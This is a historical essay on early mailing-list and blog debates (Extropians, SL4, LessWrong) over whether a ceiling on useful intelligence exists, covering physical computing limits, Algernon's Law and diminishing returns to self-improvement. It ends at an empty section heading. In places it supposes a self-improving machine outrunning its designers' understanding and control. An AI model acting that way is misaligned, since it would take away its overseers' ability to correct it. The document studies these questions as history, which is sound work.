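# Early online debates about a ceiling on useful intelligence, and their influence on AI safety

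## The communities and the question they argued about

A ceiling on useful intelligence is a level beyond which more intelligence is impossible, requires too many resources, or makes little practical difference. From the mid-1990s, members of a few mailing lists, and later of two blogs, argued over whether such a level exists and how close it is to human intelligence. If it is close, machines may match people without ever having much more effect on the world than people do. But a machine somewhat more intelligent than its designers might improve itself until they could no longer understand or control it, if the ceiling is far above the human level. Several participants later founded or shaped the study of AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

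### The argument they started from

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument in 1965, and Vinge (1993) quoted the core of it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

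Good concluded more than his definition and premise support. They show that the machine would outperform human designers, but not that it could design something better than itself, or that its successor could do the same again without the work getting harder. There could be a ceiling at any of those steps, and most of the objections in the later debates concern one of them.

Good described the intelligence explosion as early as 1959, and the mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea in the late 1940s, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Von Neumann supposed that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. This sets a minimum level for self-improvement but leaves open whether there is a ceiling.

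Vinge, who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He began from the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that is "awake", a large network that wakes up together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He assumed that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. Once such minds drove progress, it would speed up, and they would create still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He thought governments could not stop this because the advantage of getting there first was too great. He concluded that the human era would end soon after, and he called the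 event the Singularity, a point where existing models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge offered little support for the step to ever shorter intervals beyond the remark that there "seems no reason" why it would not happen. People who believed in a ceiling were, in effect, trying to supply a reason. Vinge himself described a failure scenario in which hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. The world would then have very powerful computers and a golden age, but progress would end.

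He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a qualitatively better mind. To suggest the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's life would add up to any human insight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that many later writers used. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far more capable than the most gifted people in almost every area, from social skills to wisdom and creative work in science. It could run on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community.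 The definition does not address how far intelligence can rise above the human level, so superintelligence could exist and still have a ceiling not far above it.

### Where the arguments took place

The oldest venue was the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 according to Muehlhauser. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, whose president was the philosopher Max More. Extropians wanted to use science and technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable copy of the archive, lists among the notable members Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmers Hal Finney and Wei Dai, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Hanson organised a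 symposium on Vinge's essay, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and the list hosted the open part of it in September 1998.

Newcomers to the list received a long welcome message. The version in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, which the list's manager posted in October 1996 (McFadzean, 1996), described the list as a place for new information and "not as a forum for debating the basics". It recommended several books, including Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The first of the five Extropian principles was "Boundless Expansion".

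None of this ruled out arguments for a ceiling. In a passage that McFadzean included, Finney said he was glad to debate people who found Extropian ideas impractical, once they had done the reading, but he thought messages from people who found the ideas immoral wasted everyone's time. A limit on intelligence is a practical obstacle, so it was a fair subject. But anyone who raised it was addressing readers who had joined because they disliked limits.

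Two narrower lists followed. The Singularitarian list opened in March 1999 for people trying to bring about the Singularity. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, restricted membership and ruled out debate about the Singularity itself. The second list, SL4, mattered more to the history of these arguments. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

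SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky devised. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* invited readers to find the level of future technology they could face with "calm acceptance". Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was meant to measure what a person could take in stride, regardless of what they knew. Level four was the Singularity. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said advanced topics had priority over repeating the basics. About 200 people read it in 2002.

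List members disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass people. Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the division between those who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected a soft one. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far greater ability within hours to months, and a soft takeoff takes years to decades. Both sides could still assume that intelligence had plenty of room to grow above the human level, so anyone who doubted this was questioning a more basic assumption. The list was still in use when Riikonen (2009) passed on a newspaper report in *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, but two years later members were discussing whether to close it.

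Goertzel was also central to the AGI list, named for artificial general intelligence. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalled that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the phrase around 2002, when Goertzel and a co-editor needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used it. In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said his serious community-building began in 2005.

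The list drew people who were trying to build such systems, and it carried messages as late as 2024. Its name reflected its main assumption, that general intelligence is a single subject on which engineers can make progress, though members questioned even this. A message of July 2008, *Response to Abram Demski message of Monday, July 14, 2008 10:59 AM*, is part of a bad-tempered thread in which one member urged another to give reasons for his criticisms. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of posts about a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, one poster defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. The poster argued that, by this definition, any machine with finite computing power will always be better at some complex goals than at others.

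Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. It was about error in human judgement, and readers could follow most of it without having an opinion about machines. Its early contributors included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Finney, so part of its core came from the Extropians list. In late 2008 the blog carried a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on AI takeoff. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog that still runs, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* calls those posts, known as the "Sequences", the site's philosophical heritage.

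A year after the launch, Dai (2010) warned prospective members in *everything-list and the Singularity* to know the material before posting, and especially before disagreeing with anyone. He named Bayesianism (treating beliefs as probabilities that evidence should shift), the psychology of biases, and Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Dai asked members to agree more on how to argue, and less about the future, than the Extropians' welcome message did.

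### Four claims under one word

When people on these lists spoke of a limit to intelligence, they could mean any of four things.

- Physics or logic sets a limit. Bostrom pointed out that a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold only so much information. Expansion into space at no more than the speed of light adds volume only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outruns any cube. So computing power cannot grow exponentially for ever, unless new physics turns up.
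- Improvement becomes too hard. Yudkowsky, replying to More in *Singularity Analysis*, granted that a seed AI, his term for a program built to rewrite and improve itself, could stall "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". He had a precedent in EURISKO, an early program that discovered its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains for itself. He guessed that this was the last bottleneck on the way up, and said it was just a guess.
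- Nothing remains that a human could not in principle understand. Greater minds may be quicker and remember more, but a person with enough time and paper could follow them. This is the universality argument, and it conflicts with what Vinge's speeded-up dog suggests.
- More intelligence stops changing outcomes. Smarter minds are possible, but events turn on other things, such as how long an experiment takes to run.

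Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. Suppose each model of a weather-forecasting machine designs the next. If only the physical limit is real, each redesign is easy, the methods soon become impossible for humans to follow, and every gain saves more crops, until the machine is doing all the computing its matter and energy allow.

If difficulty is instead the only obstacle, physics permits far better forecasts and farmers would pay for them, though no human could follow how they worked. The project stalls because each redesign takes twice the effort of the one before. If only universality holds, redesigns remain easy and valuable, no physical limit stops them, and a meteorologist with enough notebooks and centuries could still check every step. In the remaining case, the machine keeps improving easily, in ways no human could follow, long after farmers have all the warning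 they can act on.

The difference matters because an argument against one of these claims may not refute another. For example, a calculation that physics allows computers far faster than brains rules out a nearby physical limit, but not the possibility that nobody, human or machine, can work out how to use such computers.

### Answered, dropped and lost

An objection counts as answered when someone has responded to its premise with a relevant argument or evidence, whether or not the objector agreed. It counts as dropped when the discussion moved on before anyone replied, or when the only replies addressed a different claim. "Answered" is weaker than "refuted", since the answer may be wrong. Later evidence can also answer an objection that the original participants dropped.

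The test does not depend on who conceded, and an exchange from April 2010 shows why. It took place on the everything-list, a philosophy mailing list that Dai had set up in 1998, in the thread under Dai's message recommending LessWrong. A newcomer writing as Skeletori objected that self-improvement is a search through a vast space by guesswork and rules of thumb, and that such searches bring diminishing returns and long plateaus. Jason Resch suggested that a program that designs computer chips would evolve faster if it moved onto each faster chip it designed. He added that human minds copied into computers might run a million times faster than brains, so their progress would seem runaway to an outside observer. The next day Skeletori agreed with everything, having decided that the Singularity meant only a large speed-up in events.

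The chip program is relevant to the objection because it shows how gains could feed back into the search. But it does not show whether the difficulty of the next design grows faster than the speed of the chips, and the copied minds are relevant only to speed. Skeletori's agreement does not settle that question. Resch later proposed a ceiling of his own. He thought the complexity of a mind's environment limits its intelligence, and that the memory available to represent an artificial environment limits how complex that environment can be.

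The test is harder to apply to the early years because the surviving archives are incomplete. Muehlhauser wrote that the Extropians' discussions from before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers. But Dai, who put a copy of the archive where search engines could find it, noticed that it contained posts from 1996 and 1997. In October 1996, McFadzean posted a welcome message telling subscribers to expect a public archive, so the private period had probably ended by then. Even so, most of the list's first five years are unavailable, including the months after Vinge's essay appeared.

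Fragments from the private period survive elsewhere. For example, Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded posting statistics to the Cypherpunks, a cryptography mailing list, where a copy remains. The record from 1996 onward is large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The archive of the successor list begins about a year and a half after that record ends.

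Even where the archive is complete, it is hard to tell why a post got no reply. In the message, McFadzean asked subscribers not to post "me-too" messages, so agreement left few traces, and advised anyone who was annoyed to ignore the offender or reply off the list. McFadzean also warned that arguments against the most basic Extropian positions were "likely to be refuted, and finally ignored", so someone may have refuted an ignored argument years before. SL4 also had a chat room, which according to its website had a dozen or more people in it at any hour, and members could have replied to posts there.

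A verdict that an objection was dropped is therefore more tentative than a verdict that it was answered. Anyone can read and judge the text that answers an objection, but "dropped" means only that no reply has been found, and one recovered message could overturn that.

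## Limits from physics and from the human brain, 1993 to 2002

List members had two reasons to expect a ceiling, neither of which depended on a theory of how machines would improve themselves. The first was that physics limits how much any machine can compute, whoever designs it. The second was that human brains stopped growing long ago, even though more intelligence would seem to help anyone who had it.

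### Signal speed, heat and the size of parts

No signal travels faster than light, so communication between distant parts of a large machine is delayed. Computing also produces heat that would melt the machine if it weren't removed. Smaller parts shorten the delays, but below a certain size random thermal motion, quantum effects and cosmic rays cause errors, and packing parts closely makes the heat harder to remove.

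List members explored these limits through the "Jupiter brain", an imaginary computer the size of a planet. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of converting the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run copies of himself. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec estimated how many people could be stored in the matter of the solar system. He assumed that engineers could store one bit in every few atoms, and that a person with a body and immediate surroundings takes up 10^18 bits. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms, so it could hold roughly 10^37 people. In May 1999, a list member estimated that a Jupiter brain 100,000 kilometres across could carry out about 10^49 instructions a second, though a signal would need about a second to cross it.

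Sandberg's essay "The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects" appeared at the end of 1999. Hanson (1999) announced it in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, with an abstract that listed limits on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication. One of Sandberg's designs, "Zeus", is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material. Although he assumed that only 1% of its connections run over long distances, optical links fill more than 99.9% of the volume, and all the computing and memory sits in an outer layer 1.35 kilometres deep.

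Sandberg later set out the main arithmetic in a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A signal travelling at the speed of light, c, takes 2R/c seconds to cross a machine of radius R. For the machine's parts to stay in step, each step must last at least about that long. A machine that takes a billion steps a second can have a radius of at most about 15 centimetres. One with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, about the size of the Earth, could take only 25 steps a second, while neurons can fire up to about 100 times a second.

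Sandberg gave R = 3σT⁴/P as the largest radius for a machine that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. T is the highest temperature the machine can stand, P is the heat it produces per cubic metre, and σ is a physical constant. At 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts, a machine that produced heat as densely as a brain could have a radius of up to 2 kilometres. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, which he used as a rough figure for modern processors, the limit is 29 centimetres.

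The size of the parts matters even more. A part of radius r cannot switch in less time than light takes to cross it, and about 1/r³ such parts fit into a unit of volume. The number of computations per second in that volume therefore cannot exceed about c/r⁴, where c is the speed of light, so halving the size of the parts raises the limit sixteenfold.

Designers can trade these limits against one another. Sandberg calculated that slowing one type of circuit to 3% of its full speed would cut its heat a thousandfold. The largest machine would then have a radius of 470 kilometres instead of 470 metres and would do about 30 million times as much computing in total.

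Others on the list thought the Jupiter brain was a bad design. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, argued that an object the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He preferred to spread the computers in shells around a star. Brown (1999), in *Ultimate Limits to Computation*, accepted that gravity and signal delay impose limits but denied that these greatly restrict the useful size of a computing system. He argued that most hard problems do not need all the parts of a system to stay synchronized, as long as messages cross it in a small fraction of the time the problem takes. He imagined millions of computers spread over a few tens of light-years.

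Brown's reply holds for the total amount of computing. But a message would take decades to cross his system, so the system looks more like a civilisation than a single mind, and a civilisation is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

### What 20 watts would allow

The heat limit allows far more computation than the brain performs. Erasing a bit resets a memory cell to a standard state regardless of what it held before. Because two possible states become one, the lost information has to leave the machine as heat. The minimum heat per bit is k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at this minimum.

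Bostrom estimated in 1998 that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. For the higher figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits per signal, then rounded to the nearest power of ten. He thought the true value might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. The lower figure came from Moravec, who worked out how much computing power a robot needs to match the human retina's edge detection and scaled that up to the whole brain.

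Bostrom's higher figure for the brain is in bits of signal and Moravec's is in computer instructions, so neither gives the number of bits erased. If each operation erased one bit, 20 watts would allow between 70,000 and 70 million times as much computing as the brain does. If each operation erased a thousand bits, it would allow between 70 and 70,000 times as much.

The gap could also be wider. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, so it erases very little and avoids most of the energy use that erasure requires. A machine at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, would need only a hundredth as much energy to erase each bit as one at room temperature.

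In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (1999), the physicist Seth Lloyd ignored the power supply and calculated what a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could do if it used all its mass-energy for computing. It would perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second on 10^31 bits, at a temperature of about a billion degrees. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but its speed would be more than 10^33 times Bostrom's higher estimate for the brain.

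### Why the physical limits settled so little

These numbers rule out a physical limit near the human level but little else. Someone could accept them all and still expect the first human-level machine to stay at that level for fifty years, or to far surpass people within a week.

Yudkowsky allowed for a final limit of this kind in *Singularity Analysis*. He wrote that self-improvement could continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at a level "unimaginably far above human intelligence". All three outcomes were compatible with More's doubt that machines would move quickly from human-level to drastically superhuman intelligence.

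Yet members of the list argued at length about the outermost limits, because Yudkowsky would not concede even those. In October 1997 he challenged anyone to name a practical limit that is mathematically unbreakable under the known laws of physics. If known theory contained a single loophole, he counted the limit as practical, and he expected superintelligences to get past practical limits. He relied heavily on the Tipler cylinder, a massive rotating cylinder that, according to general relativity, would let a traveller return to the past. A computer that could use one would have no speed limit.

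Sandberg answered that the challenge was useful only if Yudkowsky kept to known physics or likely extensions of it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky could always win by appealing to angels or a "pink unicorn force". Sandberg also objected to negative matter, which Yudkowsky had proposed as a way around the limit on how much information a region can hold. Sandberg said that if negative matter existed, empty space would decay into it. Yudkowsky replied that physicists already allow negative energy between two plates placed close together, so a superintelligence could compute there.

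Sandberg made the stronger argument in this exchange. Tipler's solution describes an infinitely long cylinder, and an equation that permits something does not show that anyone could make it. Yudkowsky had also set a burden of proof that almost no proposed limit could meet.

They returned to the subject in June 1999, after a physics news story gave Yudkowsky the idea that engineers might fold many Jupiter brains into small pockets of space. Yudkowsky (1999), in *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains*, pointed out that even human intelligence keeps raising the apparent limits of physics, and wrote: "I don't think there *is* a ceiling." Someone, probably Finney, replied that science had arguably discovered more limits as it advanced, since nobody before the twentieth century suspected that light sets a speed limit or that the uncertainty principle exists. Sandberg had also posted a proof that wormholes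 are impossible, which the others were ignoring. The writer of the reply concluded that there was no basis for guessing whether future discoveries would help. Yudkowsky answered that these were laws but not limits, since a traveller might bend space and arrive early without outrunning light locally.

A few months earlier, in February 1999, Yudkowsky had sent a message more relevant to the first intelligent machines. He distinguished the ultimate limits on "galactic civilizations a billion years hence" from the bottlenecks that early AIs might meet. He argued that people already believed time and progress would remove such bottlenecks, and that greater intelligence would remove them just as surely as a million years of work. His distinction reasonably sets the physical limits aside, but his argument about bottlenecks is a claim about how hard the next improvement will be.

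### Algernon's Law

The argument from the human brain concerns intelligence just above the human level. If greater intelligence were easy to produce and useful to have, natural selection should have produced it already. Humans have stayed at roughly their current level, so greater intelligence is probably hard to produce, has offsetting drawbacks, or is of little use.

Yudkowsky gave the lists their standard version of this argument before anyone used it against him. He announced it to the Extropians in *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), a message that also announced a page urging readers to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The full statement is in *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky 1996): "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence rises after an operation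 and then collapses.

He reasoned that the human brain had expanded recently and quickly, but that all the major simple mutations must have occurred by now. If one of them had greatly increased intelligence without a serious drawback, it would have spread. Any simple change that still looks promising must therefore have a hidden drawback.

Yudkowsky meant this as advice for people who wanted to enhance brains, much as Murphy's Law is advice for engineers. He suggested several ways around it. Surgeons might accept a trade-off, for example by giving one mental ability more neurons and leaving others with fewer. They might combine changes that are harmful individually but work well together, which natural selection would take eons to assemble. And people might want abilities that don't help them pass on their genes, such as concentrating on one task for life without burning out.

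Readers disagreed about how much Algernon's law ruled out. Clark (1996), in *Algernon's Law ?*, argued that nature need not have produced every good idea already, since it never produced the wheel. A few months later the list argued about drugs that improve thinking, an exchange quoted in Yudkowsky (1997), *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*. Sandberg thought a drug with no side effects very unlikely, and Carl Feynman said that the law forbade one. Michael Bowling objected that the law implied only that an enhanced person's genes would be at a disadvantage, and that it set no limit on how intelligent the person could become.

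Yudkowsky came to read the law narrowly. When the writer Damien Broderick asked in June 2002 what had happened to it, Yudkowsky replied that it covers only enhancements that could easily have arisen as a single mutation, or by an obvious series of small steps, and that had a long time to do so. On this reading, the law does not apply to a machine that people design from scratch.

### The admission of 1998 and the replies

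Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Singularity Analysis* that the broader argument was harder to dismiss. He noted that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence. That might be a coincidence, but it might also mark a universal bottleneck, in which case the same level would be a reasonable guess for where AIs would halt. He had formulated Algernon's Law himself, and wrote, "Truly I am hoist on my own petard". With support from evolution, he thought, More's hypothesis "begins to sound almost inevitable".

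His main reply was that brains do not redesign themselves. Genes specify a process that wires the brain, and that process is far less intelligent than the person it produces. Any bottleneck would be in the wiring process. A seed AI would use its full intelligence to rewrite the program that makes it intelligent, and nothing in human history shows what would happen then.

In a message to Hanson in September 1998, Yudkowsky used letters to distinguish evolution improving humans, where B improves A, from a seed AI improving itself, where C improves C. Hanson asked what Yudkowsky based his forecasts on, if not comparison with other cases of intelligence growing. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the system and based his forecasts on how he thought it would work. No self-enhancing intelligence existed in nature for him to compare it with.

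This reply answers the biological objection by giving a reason to doubt that the human plateau is much evidence about machines. But it only removes evidence for a ceiling, without providing any that a machine would get past the human level. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing several times in the essay that More could be right. His positive case rested on a separate argument about how efficiency rises with intelligence.

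He also replied that large brains need a lot of energy, recalling that the brain uses about 20% of the body's supply. He argued that brains stopped growing because the benefit of extra neurons no longer outweighed the energy they required. A machine with a power supply does not have this problem. He believed that extra neurons would improve human thinking considerably, though he admitted that his evidence was personal and hard to prove.

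If the energy reply is right and extra neurons were not worth the food they required, then extra intelligence brought our ancestors only modest benefits. Perhaps hunter-gatherers had few ways to use it, and a machine with access to laboratories and markets would have many more. Or perhaps the benefits of intelligence diminish generally, as believers in a ceiling on usefulness would expect. The brain's energy needs alone are consistent with either explanation. Yudkowsky returned to the growth of human ancestors' brains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

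### Pelvises, coneheads and the limits of neurons

SL4 members took up the subject in January 2002 in a thread called "obstacles to unbounded intelligence". A member named Ben, almost certainly Goertzel, cited the neurobiologist William Calvin's *The Ascent of Mind* for the view that human brains are no bigger because women's pelvises could not evolve to open wider, so babies with larger heads could not have been born.

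Broderick replied on 26 January that Calvin was far from the first to make this point. He asked what was wrong with coneheads, since a skull need not expand evenly in all directions and a longer brain could still pass through the same opening. He also asked why there were no superintelligent kangaroos, since their young finish growing in a pouch. He concluded that the human skull was "legacy code", an accident of ancestry with "nothing cosmic about it".

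The same message also discussed scaling in AI. Ben had said that his own system used some tricks that seemed to work, but that he did not know how well they would scale, and that finding out would take very hard mathematics. Broderick tentatively offered a news item about simulated clusters of particles. Researchers had found that a cluster of 100 million particles was not just a scaled-up version of one with 100,000. Methods that work in a small system may therefore behave differently in a large one, a concern that does not depend on whether the human pelvis limits brain size.

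The birth-canal explanation came up again on the Extropians list that June, when Mark Walker imagined a single mutation that gave people a much larger cortex, the brain's outer layer. He suggested that it might never have spread because the babies' heads were too large, and that a caesarean section might avoid the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that the reasoning was valid, so Algernon's Law could hold even when the obstacle had nothing to do with intelligence.

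In a stronger biological argument, the neurons themselves are the obstacle. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, measured intelligence by how much memory a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time. Larger brains need longer nerve fibres, and fibres carry signals faster only if they are thicker. They calculated that quadrupling the brain's volume would raise its performance by only 25%, or 15% once they allowed for extra blood vessels. At eight times the volume, performance would fall because the blood vessels would crowd out neurons.

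They concluded that humans may be close to the most intelligent creatures that neurons can support. But their measure deliberately leaves out the quality of the brain's methods, so a brain that used its memories more cleverly would score no higher. Their limits also come from blood supply and the speed of nerve signals, which is about 1 to 10 metres a second. Neither limit applies to silicon, and they presented computers as the brain's new competitor.

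### When people can improve on evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned these scattered replies into a general test. For any proposed enhancement, they asked why humans had not already evolved it. They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge and accepted three kinds of answer.

- The trade-offs have changed. Food was scarce for most of human history, so an enhancement that burns more calories would have been harmful then and may be harmless now.
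- People want different things from what natural selection favours. A trait can be good for a person without leading to more surviving offspring.
- People have tools and materials that evolution lacked. The authors advised caution here, because evolution has often achieved with simple means what engineers still cannot.

The energy and birth-canal explanations both belong under the first answer. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. Modern obstetrics has partly removed the limit on head size. Babies' brains might also have evolved to grow for longer after birth, but a long childhood was much more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now. Bostrom and Sandberg concluded that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, or gave people more mental energy, could pass the test.

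A drug that lets people sleep less does not pass this test as easily. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could do with less of it. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and cutting it might impair them. According to Algernon's Law, enhancers should expect a hidden drawback. This test also requires them to identify the drawback and show that it no longer matters.

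Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, revised the third answer and called it "evolutionary incapacity". Evolution may never have produced a trait even if it would have helped our ancestors, whereas an engineer can start from a goal and work backwards. They also suggested that fairly small changes to the brain might make people much better at formal mathematics and literacy, because natural selection had hardly favoured those skills specifically.

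Both papers are about improving people, and their figures do not show that bigger brains would bring very large gains. The 2008 paper gives a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, and the 2021 paper gives about 0.4. These correlations imply that brain size accounts for about 11% to 16% of the variation in ability.

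## Whether each improvement gets harder, 1996 to 2000

Physics and biology may allow intelligence far above the human level, but a machine would still have to reach it one improvement at a time, and each improvement might be harder than the last. Members of the Extropians list were arguing about this by September 1996, in a thread that began as a discussion of whether advanced civilisations would bother to colonise space.

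Eugene Leitl, who posted from a university in Munich, had told Hanson that feedback loops in which intelligence increases intelligence had no precedent. Hanson thought the precedent was obvious, because research improves education and better-educated people do better research. Leitl granted this but said individual minds had stayed virtually constant and only their cooperation had improved. He expected a loop that would increase both the number of minds and the ability of each one, "on a week-to-month scale".

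In *What is Intelligence?*, Hanson (1996) asked where Leitl thought intelligence resides. Hanson argued that a brain that runs faster gets through more thoughts, and one that acquires better concepts knows more, but neither becomes more intelligent. To Hanson, Leitl seemed to be relying on some "special central quality" that had never changed but would explode once minds could alter their own hardware. Hanson suspected that there might be little beyond speed and knowledge. In that case, altering the hardware would bring one big jump in speed, then diminishing returns as the easy speed-ups ran out.

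Vinge's speeded-up dog suggests that intelligence involves more than speed and schooling, since neither would teach a dog algebra. But the dog is evidence of only one qualitative step, between dogs and people. There may or may not be another step above people, and if there is, it could be easy or hard to take.

A week later another member gave a short argument for fast feedback. Computers will contribute a real share of the intelligence of future minds, computers improve exponentially, and more intelligent minds can improve intelligence faster, so the feedback loop will be fast. Hanson replied that computers had improved at a roughly constant rate for about four decades. Over the same period the world economy had at least doubled and the computer industry had doubled many times. Companies had hired many more researchers, who knew more than their predecessors and had far more computers to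 work with. Yet the rate of improvement had hardly changed. Either these advantages made little difference, or they helped but the design problem had been getting harder at about the same pace. He asked how intelligent researchers would have to become, or how many computers they would need, before the promised effect appeared.

Finney added that feedback was already occurring, since nobody could have designed the chips of 1996 without the computers of a few years earlier. He thought the industry needed this feedback just to keep up its usual rate of progress, because people make the easiest improvements first. He also raised the possibility, which he jokingly called "unextropian", that computing might grow like yeast in a jar, which multiplies exponentially until it runs short of something.

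### The symposium of 1998

Hanson organised his symposium on Vinge's essay because conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. By his account, he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge responded to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list. Hanson had invited people well beyond the list's members, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong. None of those four commented, so Good did not defend his own argument, and Hanson was the only economist to comment on what was largely a question about growth.

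Hanson wanted Vinge to elaborate on his claims and defend them or, failing that, general agreement that Vinge had not supported them. On 16 September Vinge reduced his concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence looked achievable and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past progress. He did not include how fast that progress would be. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle," and complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about speed. Most of the detailed argument about speed was between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who also replied to More.

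More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that much more intelligent machines would quickly follow. He thought a human-level mind would be easy to speed up, but the faster mind would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. A fast AI would do many years of thinking in one year, but a community of people can do the same by dividing the work. Without "fundamentally better ideas about intelligence", he argued, more speed would not help much, so large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

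Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, made a similar point about hardware. If engineers can model a small insect's intelligence today and have a million times the memory and speed in forty years, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects" unless someone also finds better designs.

More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they cannot edit their own brains, whereas an AI might read and change its own program. His point about ideas is stronger. If progress depends on rare insights, it matters whether a thousand people thinking for a year are as likely to have one as a single mind thinking for a thousand years. More assumed that they are, but nobody had evidence either way.

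### Hanson's case

Hanson questioned whether smarter minds would improve themselves ever faster, because if they make the easiest improvements first, the remaining ones will be harder. He wrote that some people picture an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. They treat intelligence as a multiplier that shortens every mental task, and they assume that the task "make myself 1% smarter" stays equally hard each time. On those assumptions, the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent within a finite time.

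He gave several examples. Students learn how to learn as they go, but teachers cover the most valuable concepts first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but they rose steadily rather than ever faster. And for decades computers had made engineers more capable without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the engineers' "design tasks got harder."

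In his economic argument, Hanson distinguished the size of the economy from its growth rate. If every calculation in the world suddenly took half as long, many products would become cheaper to make and world output would jump, but the economy would not necessarily grow any faster afterward. Hanson allowed that growth rates may rise with the size of the economy, but that process had been going on for millennia, and he saw no reason to expect it to run faster than its history suggested.

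Hanson was disputing how fast intelligence would increase, and his argument does not imply a ceiling. He expected human minds to be copied into computers within about a century, with spurts of growth as people made the easy modifications to them.

### Getting 1% smarter, again and again

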